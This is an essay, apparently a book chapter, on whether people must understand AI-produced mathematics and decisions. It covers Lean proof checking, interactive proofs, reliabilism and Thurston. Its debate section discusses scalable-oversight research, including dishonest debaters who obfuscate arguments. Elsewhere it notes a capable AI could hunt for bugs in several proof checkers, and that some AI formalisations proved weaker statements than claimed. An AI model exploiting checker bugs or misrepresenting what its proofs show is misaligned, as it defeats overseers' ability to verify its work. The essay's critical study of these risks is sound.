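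Many ideas that experts once could not understand are now part of an ordinary education, often because someone found a better way to write them down. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in twenty equations. In the 1880s Oliver Heaviside rewrote the core of it as the four equations that physics students learn today.

Mathematicians have simplified proofs in the same way. The prime number theorem approximates the number of primes up to a large number *x* as *x* divided by its natural logarithm. The true count up to a million is 78,498, about 8% higher than the formula's 72,382. Up to a billion, the true count is about 5% higher, and the percentage shrinks towards zero as *x* grows.

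Carl Friedrich Gauss suspected a rule of this kind in the 1790s, but nobody proved it until 1896, when Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin did so independently. Hadamard's paper was 22 pages long and de la Vallée Poussin's was much longer. Both used the zeta function, ζ, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. They first showed that ζ is never zero at a point whose real part is 1. To get from there to a count of primes, they needed laborious estimates of how ζ behaves far from the origin.

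Later mathematicians simplified both stages. In 1898 Franz Mertens based the first on the fact that 3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ is never negative, which a school pupil can check because it equals 2(1 + cos θ)². From this it follows that the product

ζ(σ)³ · |ζ(σ + *it*)|⁴ · |ζ(σ + 2*it*)|

is at least 1 whenever σ is greater than 1. Now suppose that ζ were zero at 1 + *it*, and let σ approach 1. The first factor would grow like 1/(σ − 1)³, the second would shrink at least as fast as (σ − 1)⁴, and the third would stay bounded. The whole product would shrink to zero, which is impossible if it is always at least 1. So ζ has no zero there.

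The second stage took longer to simplify. Around 1930 Norbert Wiener and Shikao Ikehara avoided the difficult estimates, but they relied on advanced results about Fourier transforms, which break functions into waves. In 1980 Donald Newman avoided both the estimates and the Fourier results by integrating around a finite loop, a technique students learn in a first course on complex analysis. His paper was four pages long, as was Don Zagier's 1997 presentation of the proof.

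Four pages slightly understates the work, because a reader first needs to know complex analysis, which takes months to learn. But students learn it once and use it for many other results. In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch argues that better explanations in one subject tend to improve the concepts and language people use in others. Knowledge can therefore grow and become easier to understand at the same time. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh discusses how reasoning machines might change the conceptual language of mathematics, and gives earlier examples of such shifts.

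One success does not show that every long proof has a short version. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, took up thousands of journal pages. Mathematicians have been publishing a simplified version since 1994, and it already fills many volumes. Simplification can also be slow. It took 84 years to get from the first proofs of the prime number theorem, which were already readable, to Newman's version. According to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, the note announcing the Riemann proof was also four pages long, but the formal proof was the enormous Lean archive. With AI's help, people may now simplify such proofs much faster than before.

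### AI as a patient teacher

A machine that can find a difficult proof may also be able to teach it. A student could ask for the same explanation ten times, at any hour and at any level, which few human experts have time for. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker (2026) lists many uses for AI, from proving theorems to proofreading exams. The most important for his purposes is that it has helped him understand mathematical ideas better. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, also asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics.

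Both are trained mathematicians who can judge a model's output. Idrissi finds that models still need considerable supervision. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He does not treat agreement between the models as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. A beginner could also ask several models, but would struggle to read the argument critically. Teaching a concept that no person had ever had would be harder still, and only experiments can show how well machines do that.

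Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, imagines a machine that answers the most pressing open questions and writes beautiful expositions of the answers. He argues that this alone would not produce human understanding. People would still have to do the learning, and even a good teacher can help only those who have the time and a reason to learn. Litt wants to preserve the seminars and conversations in which thousands of people slowly resolve their confusion. He believes that human understanding can deepen even as machines take over more of the research, but only if universities change.

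### More than anyone can read

Even if Deutsch is right that a willing student can learn any explanation a machine produces, people might not understand most of what machines produce, because people learn slowly and machines keep getting faster. The quantity of machine output is therefore a more serious objection than the claim that machines might use concepts alien to people.

*Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and that within a day the company had withdrawn three and revised 14 more. At a week per paper, one mathematician would need nearly 14 years to study them all. Sharing the work helps, but in many fields few people could understand the papers. A specialist once told Grossman that "maybe 20 or 30" people in the world could understand her work.

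According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found that people process at most about 10 bits of information per second. They based the figure on tasks such as typing, solving Rubik's cubes and memory contests. BrainFacts' *Can't This Thing Go Any Faster?* (2025) adds that everything a person could absorb in a lifetime would fit on a thumb drive. At 10 bits per second, a person would absorb about four gigabytes in a hundred years.

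Deutsch can reply that bits are the wrong measure, since a short explanation can cover a huge number of facts. He argued that one person might still *understand* everything that anyone understands, even if nobody can know every known fact. Nobody could memorise every observation of the planets, but many astrophysicists understand the planets' motions as well as anyone does, because general relativity explains them all.

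This reply works when one theory covers many results. If the solutions to 372 open problems rely on many unrelated ideas, a reader has to learn each idea separately. Machines may help find theories that connect these ideas, but people would have to learn those theories too. Deutsch gives good reasons to expect unification, but not to expect it to happen as fast as machines produce new results.

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. Other parts of the work, such as thinking of theorems and reorganising proofs for clarity, have not sped up as much. Similarly, if planes flew ten times faster, a trip from London to Rome would not take a tenth of the time, because you would still have to get to the airport and wait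 to board. The blogger argues that doing mathematics surely includes understanding it, and that this limits how fast a person can do it, however good AI becomes.

If understanding takes up a quarter of the time on a project and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes at most four times faster, or ten times faster if understanding takes up a tenth. A machine working alone has no such limit, so as it speeds up, people will understand a smaller share of what it finds. dynomight still thinks that mathematics could go "a lot" faster with a human brain in the loop. Better explanations and AI tutors would raise the limit by helping people understand more quickly.

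People can also choose what to understand. Nobody has tried to learn every true statement in mathematics, and most are not worth learning. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that when machines can prove theorems on demand, deciding which questions are worth talking about becomes a central part of a mathematician's job. He thinks most theorems matter only because people value them, so a machine cannot make this decision for us. If he is right, people can ignore most machine results and still understand the mathematics they care about.

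But they need to know the subject to choose well. Braverman puts the number of research mathematicians in American universities at roughly 8,000, and says the community's judgement is credible only if plenty of people are actively doing mathematics. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan fears that brilliant results will accumulate while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability to understand them. *The Dark Night of Mathematics* is more pessimistic. Its author has heard mathematicians say they will still have a place in appraising and understanding what AI produces, and considers this a story they tell themselves to cope. These doubts are about whether people will keep studying mathematics, not about what they could understand if they did.

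Choosing what to study also works better for theorems than for most other machine outputs. A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a mathematician can read the statement and decide whether the proof deserves a year of study. If nobody studies the proof, little harm follows. But people who apply for a loan or wait for a diagnosis do not choose which decisions a machine makes about them.

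## The view that checking an output is enough

Defenders of this view think people need good grounds for trusting a machine's output, and that understanding it is only one possible ground. Most patients, for example, could not say how a blood test works. They rely on the result because the laboratory has a good record, and few people would call that careless. Defenders think people can treat a machine's output the same way.

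### Nobody understands everything they rely on

The philosopher John Hardwig made the general case in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He discussed a physics paper on the lifetime of charm particles that had 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig argued that if you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, then you have good reasons to believe the claim, even if you could not follow the expert's reasons. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with less well-founded beliefs.

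Mathematicians depend on each other too. About a hundred authors contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, in several hundred articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the part on "quasithin" groups existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Mathematicians used the theorem for two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, with a proof of about 1,200 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom formalised the whole classification, which Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, calls the longest proof in the history of mathematics.

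The theorem was true, so trusting it did no harm. But Hardwig's argument requires someone to have good reasons for believing it, and nobody had such reasons for the part about quasithin groups. In his physics example, at least one author understood each part of the work. There may be no one who understands a machine's output, and then trust in it has to be based on a check.

### The four-colour theorem

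Mathematicians faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered a smallest one. They showed, largely by hand, that it must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then showed that it could not contain any of them, so no map needs five colours. The computer's part took over a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

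The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He held that a proof must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and confirm it. No one had surveyed this proof. People accepted it partly because they believed the computer had worked properly, which is a belief about a physical machine. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed what "proof" means and let experiment into mathematics. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. He thought the appeal to a computer had the same form, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

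Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, and that surveying it does not make it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations, and that trusting a human calculator also means trusting a physical process. The history of the four-colour problem supports them, since Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof in 1879 and nobody found the mistake until Percy Heawood did eleven years later.

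Later work left few mathematicians doubting that the four colour theorem had been proved. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof, which used 633 arrangements and still relied on a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal version that the proof checker Coq could verify in full, including the computer's part. In a discussion of rules for AI-written proofs in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Timothy Chow asked whether decades of computer-assisted proofs would stop counting until a proof assistant had certified them, which he evidently thought absurd.

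None of these proofs gives a short reason why four colours are enough. *Even more on AI and math* attributes the lasting discomfort to a proof having two purposes, to make sure that a statement is correct and to give insight into why. Before computers, proofs rarely did one without the other. People who think checking is enough need a proof only to establish that the statement is correct.

### How Lean checks a proof

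A checker can be much weaker than whoever produced the answer. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He said finding these factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them within an hour, without knowing how he found them.

Formal proofs make this possible for theorems in general. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each either an axiom or a statement that follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A then B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article in this form. People skip steps their readers can fill in, but a program needs every step.

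In Lean, every statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose an AI has a function *f* that turns a proof that a number is divisible by 4 into a proof that it is even, and a proof *a* that 12 is divisible by 4. It can then submit *f*(*a*) as a proof that 12 is even. Lean's *kernel*, the comparatively small program at its centre, confirms that *a* has the type *f* requires and accepts the result. If *a* proved only that 12 is divisible by 3, the kernel would reject the step because the types would not match. To check *a* itself, the kernel unfolds the definition of divisibility. "12 is divisible by 4" means that 4 times some whole number is 12, so *a* supplies the number 3 and the kernel computes 4 × 3 to confirm that it equals 12.

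The AI can find *f* and *a* by any method, including guesswork. If the kernel works properly, it rejects any bad guess, so people can trust the proof without trusting the AI.

They do have to trust Lean. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, and could only say that they were 99% certain of it. He then led a formal proof that took about 20 work-years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) separates the reliability of Lean itself from autoformalisation, in which AI translates mathematics into formal code. He finds some reassurance about Lean's logic in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory of Lean's kind, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction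 in that version would therefore imply one in the strengthened set theory, and mathematicians have studied that theory for decades without finding any.

A proof checker can have a bug even when its underlying logic is sound. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *N* with 3*N* + 1. Lean's kernel and an independently written checker called nanoda both accepted the proof, but it was wrong. Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. An unrelated bug caused a week-old version of nanoda to accept the same expression. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour after the report.

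Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when your car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. De Moura replies that the false proof needed different bugs in two programs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected it. That is a fair defence of second checkers, but a capable AI might search for bugs in several of them at once.

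Lean's developers have since added four extra kernels that users can run on the same proof, as De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and proved that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. The official kernel checked that consistency proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a different programming language with a different compiler. Some trust is still needed, but a false proof would now have to get past several programs with different origins.

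### Catching a false claim with random questions

Lean's kernel has to check every step of a proof. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a checker who can ask random questions may not need to. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a checker with little computing power questions the prover about it.

The condition "(*x* or *y*) and (if *y* then *z*)" has three letters, each true or false, and the prover claims that exactly 4 of the 8 combinations satisfy it. A checker could try all eight, but 200 letters would give about 10⁶⁰ combinations. The following method, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in 1990, would need only 200 rounds.

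Writing 1 for true and 0 for false turns the condition into a formula,

g(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *y* + *yz*),

which equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. The formula also works for other numbers, such as *x* = 10, and this is what lets the checker ask questions the prover can't prepare for.

- In round 1 the prover adds up g over the four combinations of *y* and *z*, leaving *x* open, and sends 2*x* + 1. The checker tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 1 + 3 = 4, as claimed. The checker then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say *x* = 10, for which 2*x* + 1 is 21.
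- In round 2 the prover keeps *x* = 10, adds up g over *z* and sends 9*y*² − 28*y* + 20. At *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 this gives 20 + 1 = 21, which matches. The checker picks *y* = 3, for which the expression is 17.
- In round 3 the prover keeps both numbers and sends 34 − 51*z*. At 0 and 1 this gives 34 − 17 = 17, which matches again. The checker picks *z* = 7, for which the expression is −323.
- Finally the checker works out g(10, 3, 7) directly. It is −17 × 19 = −323, so the checker accepts.

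Suppose the prover falsely claims that the answer is 5. The checker can see from the formula that the first reply should be a straight line, so the prover has to send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 3*x* + 1. The true line is 2*x* + 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the prover escapes in this round only if the checker picks the crossing point, which has a chance of at most 1 in 101. Otherwise the prover must defend another false number in the next round (31 instead of 21, if the checker picks 10). The round 2 expressions are quadratics, which can agree at up to two points, and those in round 3 are lines again. The prover's total chance of escaping is therefore at most 4 in 101, or about 4%. If the checker picks from a billion numbers instead, this limit falls to 4 in a billion.

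Later in 1990 Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a fast checker can test a prover's answers in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These include working out who wins many board games on boards of any size. On large boards, this would take a computer longer than the age of the universe by any known method. The checker may still learn very little. With 200 letters, the checker would be almost certain how many combinations satisfy the condition but might not know any of them.

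### Debate between AI systems

Most questions cannot be turned into a formula like g. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version for ordinary language. Suppose someone wants to know whether a 300-page contract is safe to sign. One AI says it is, and another points to a clause it considers dangerous. The first cites a definition that makes the clause harmless, the second disputes the definition, and the argument narrows until a human judge only has to assess one short passage. If both debaters play perfectly and the judge can assess simple points correctly, the method can in theory settle any question in PSPACE.

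The final step is weaker than in an interactive proof because the judge has to make a judgement, which may be wrong, instead of doing a sum. A dishonest debater can also present an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras had one debater break a claim into smaller claims and the other estimate how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. Their proof assumes that small errors in these estimates don't change the answer, which may not hold for a long chain of argument.

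Experiments with people have been moderately encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reported that people judged claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed when the judge is much weaker than the system. For a gap of 400 points in Elo ratings, the scale that ranks chess players, the estimated success rate was about 52% in a debate game and less than 15% in three other games. Debate did best, but it would still fail almost half the time, which is too often for a safeguard.

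By 2026 AI models had become useful critics of mathematics written in ordinary language. In November the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them identify (Torres, 2026, *No. 035*). A reader who knows where to look may need to understand only one page to see that an argument fails.

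AI critics also make mistakes. According to Torres (2026, *No. 030*), an AI reviewer that Google tested on conference papers found 89.7% of the known errors in a small set of proofs, but its users reported that it sometimes challenged correct proofs. Someone still has to understand the disputed step well enough to decide whether the objection is right.

### Computational reliabilism

People cannot prove that tomorrow's weather forecast is correct. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek addressed cases like this in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept Humphreys' point that nobody can examine all the steps of a large simulation, but deny that anyone needs to. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that researchers may trust a simulation's results if they have evidence that the simulation is reliable. It adapts the older philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process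 that usually produces true beliefs.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. They can check whether the results hold when the model's assumptions change. They can look at how well similar simulations have done in the past. A forecaster's record, for example, is good evidence if it rained on about 70 of the last 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. Finally, they can ask experts to assess the model and its results.

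People already justify much of their trust in instruments and medicines by checking results, which doesn't require anyone to follow every step. This works best when the future resembles the past and someone can measure the outcome. Samuel Rodriques applied the second condition when he listed twelve hard biology problems for AI, choosing only those whose answers a standard laboratory could check within days to weeks (Torres, 2026, *No. 027*). A laboratory could accept a correct answer without understanding how the AI found it, but many important questions in biology would not qualify for the list.

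Comparing several results is also informative when they disagree. *No. 033* (Torres, 2026) describes a test in which thirty AI agents tried to replicate one study of gene activity in bacteria and produced eighteen incompatible methods of analysis. Someone who had run only one agent would not have known there was a problem. Even after seeing all thirty results, they would need to know the subject to decide which methods were reasonable. Under reliabilism, people therefore have to understand less, but experts still have to choose the tests and interpret the results.

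### Buzzard's four questions

Formal proof is the best case for checking, but even there people have to understand something. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof.

1. Does the statement in Lean match the one in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, that is, does Lean process it without errors?
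3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Programs can do nearly all the work on questions 2 to 4, though they may need a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Question 3 addresses code that proves something easier by quietly changing a definition. A comparison tool can catch this by comparing the proved theorem with a trusted statement. Running several kernels helps with question 4.

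A person has to answer the first question. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it compiles and looks right. People would notice this error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous, since an AI could prove the statement and everything would seem fine.

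Some statements take a long time to check because they depend on many definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts have checked carefully. The statement of Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition would probably have left a group off the list and made the theorem false. But it is indirect, and it would not work for a statement that could be wrong and still provable.

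People can also overestimate what Lean code covers. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its October results, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed it proved more. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, also notes a gap between the theorem in OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper and its Lean version.

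### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the proof people read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can break down in finite time, or "blow up", when an outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ.

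They begin with a school-level example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which is negative at *x* = 0, and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

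In the Navier–Stokes paper, one inequality bounds the size of one function in terms of another, with four more derivatives on the right-hand side than on the left. The closest Lean result uses five more, so it proves less than the paper claims. An estimate concerning the fluid's pressure also has a different bound and a substantially different proof in Lean. The Lean code proves the theorem without establishing that these steps in the paper are correct. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other, not that it is wrong.

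Such mismatches arise because the AI keeps revising its Lean proof, with the paper as a guide, until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the AI has to find a different argument to succeed. This helps someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it can mislead someone who hopes to learn from the paper why it is true.

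Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. A textbook might define a number as the smallest one with a certain property when no number has that property. Lean's library assigns the value 0 in such a case, so code about the undefined number can still compile. No computer can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop, and deciding in general whether the textbook's number exists is even harder. The theorem covers all possible texts, and people presumably can't decide every case either. It doesn't show how often AI will mistranslate the texts mathematicians actually write.

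So far AI has sometimes badly mistranslated mathematics into formal language. In spring 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had translated much of 26 textbooks into Lean, which Hales lists among the year's milestones. They relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. The researchers claimed to have formalised 56% of its target statements, but McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that, done poorly, it is more likely to do lasting damage than just waste resources. A faulty definition in a shared library can change the meaning of every later theorem that uses it.

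Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts claims that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He does not think he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Hardwig would answer that most knowledge depends on authority, and that Lean is an unusually good one. Friedman could reasonably accept that answer about whether a theorem is true, provided somebody he trusts has read its statement.

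### Decisions with nothing to prove

Reading the statement is usually far easier than reading the proof. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and Mathlib already contained a version of the statement before Claude proved it. But many decisions that machines make have no agreed statement. "This applicant should get the loan" does not follow from definitions, and people who agree on every fact about the applicant may still disagree about how much risk the bank should take or which facts it should be allowed to use.

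Engineers deal with this by choosing something they can measure, such as whether past borrowers repaid, and checking the machine against it. But somebody has to judge whether it is the right thing to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) describes a serious mistake of this kind. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a program that ranked them by the predicted cost of their treatment. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Ranking patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the cost predictions would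 not have revealed the problem, because the hospitals wanted to know who was ill.

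## The view that an output nobody understands is unfinished

People who hold this view welcome checks, but they think the purpose of research is to understand things, so work remains when a program has confirmed a result that nobody can explain. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard describing mathematicians in this situation after the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

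### Thurston's two fields

William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) is the classic statement of the view. Thurston, an American geometer, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought it a mistake to start by asking how they prove theorems, because that assumes progress consists of proving theorems. He thought people accepted that the four-colour theorem was true but still wanted to understand it, and that the quarrel over it had little to do with doubts about the proof. He saw the same desire for understanding in people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

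Thurston's example of understanding is the derivative. Students can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a function, or as what the function looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. A student who knows only the formal definition can check a calculation, but one who pictures a slope also sees at once that the derivative is zero at the top of a smooth hill. Thurston warned that the differences between these ways of thinking "start to evaporate" when people translate them into formal definitions. That is a reason to expect little insight from a proof that exists only as Lean code.

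Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. He first worked on foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, roughly like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several major theorems and wrote them up in a style that took a lot of background for granted. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising each other to stay out of it. Thurston believes the subject still had open questions, and he blames the departures on his papers, which newcomers found too hard to learn from, and on the impression that he would leave no theorems for anyone else to prove.

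When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he this time put most of his effort into explaining the background, even though this made him slow to publish proofs. He sent course notes to about 1,200 people and lectured to specialists from several fields. Many mathematicians learnt to think about these spaces as he did, and the subject flourished. He concluded that they had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof of any one theorem.

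The comparison is informative because the same person produced correct theorems both times. But it relies on Thurston's account alone, and he was defending his own work. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget its context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example of a grand insight without a complete published proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), they praised the essay but complained that it steered the discussion away from whether researchers are honest in print about what they have proved.

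### Two notions of proof

After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) replied in *After Math* that the company had produced an answer but perhaps not a solution. They compare the answer, that the equations can blow up, to the "42" that a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything, though they acknowledge that OpenAI supplied much more than one word. They base their complaint on a distinction between two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of valid deductions that a mechanical procedure can check. An *intelligible* proof conveys the ideas that make the theorem true, in a form that experts can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere.

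Until recently, mathematicians rarely had to choose between a logical proof and an intelligible one. Nobody could write a complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it, so a correct proof was good evidence that its author understood the theorem. A program can now produce such a proof without anyone understanding those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a real solution has to be both logical and intelligible. They also consider a beautiful argument unfinished if it fails to establish its theorem. Their example is Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces, which Jaffe and Quinn feared could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

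In their later article on the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle each reader can work through it alone. Nobody will do that with 17 million lines of Lean. This argument is weaker than the one about ideas. They concede that mathematicians already trust each other for results outside their own specialisms, and someone who runs the Lean files on their own computer is trusting a program that anyone else can test.

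*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) considers what would have happened if a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important. The theorem has few uses by itself. Wiles proved it by showing that the elliptic curves in a large family, which come from cubic equations, correspond to highly symmetrical functions called modular forms. By 2001 others had extended his method to every elliptic curve with rational coefficients, and number theorists still build on it. An opaque proof might have contained the same idea, but nobody could have applied it to another problem until someone had found it in the proof.

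Avigad has suggested that some formal proofs might provide a different kind of understanding from the one mathematicians usually look for. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) grants that this can happen but argues that it would show only that proofs can be valuable in more than one way, not that correctness is sufficient.

### Cohn on usefulness and technical debt

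Someone who doesn't care about mathematical ideas might still want answers from mathematicians. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that even this person needs understanding, because people who lack it don't know what to ask. The mathematical question a non-mathematician asks is probably not the one whose answer would help them most, and mathematicians who answer it in isolation are unlikely to notice. The hospitals that ranked patients by predicted cost instead of illness made this kind of mistake.

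The essay's title borrows a term from software engineering. A team takes on *technical debt* when it releases code that works but is hard to read or change, because somebody will later have to spend time fixing it. AI-generated mathematics creates a similar debt. Cohn finds current models much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions to people. Their proofs may contain new and important ideas, but they are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, and going through one carefully can be exceptionally unpleasant and slow. Human work often starts out just as messy, but its authors try hard to clean it up. A company that releases a raw machine proof gets the result and the publicity at once and leaves the cleanup to other people. They have little reason to do it, since mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, though Cohn expects this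 to change.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes the same backlog in more detail. He divides the solution of a problem into five stages: somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, somebody writes it up clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually the result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". As machines get faster, results pile up before the slowest stage. This is usually the last one. Newman's four-page proof of the prime number theorem, for example, came 84 years after the theorem was first proved. Tao also considers the last stage the most valuable, and points out that AI companies depend on it because their models learn from theories that people have already put in order.

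As a rule of thumb, Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed talk about it at expert level. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if it has passed a formal check. Such a talk would be an examination that a person could fail, which the original essay on the inverse Turing test did not describe.

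### What credit for theorems leaves out

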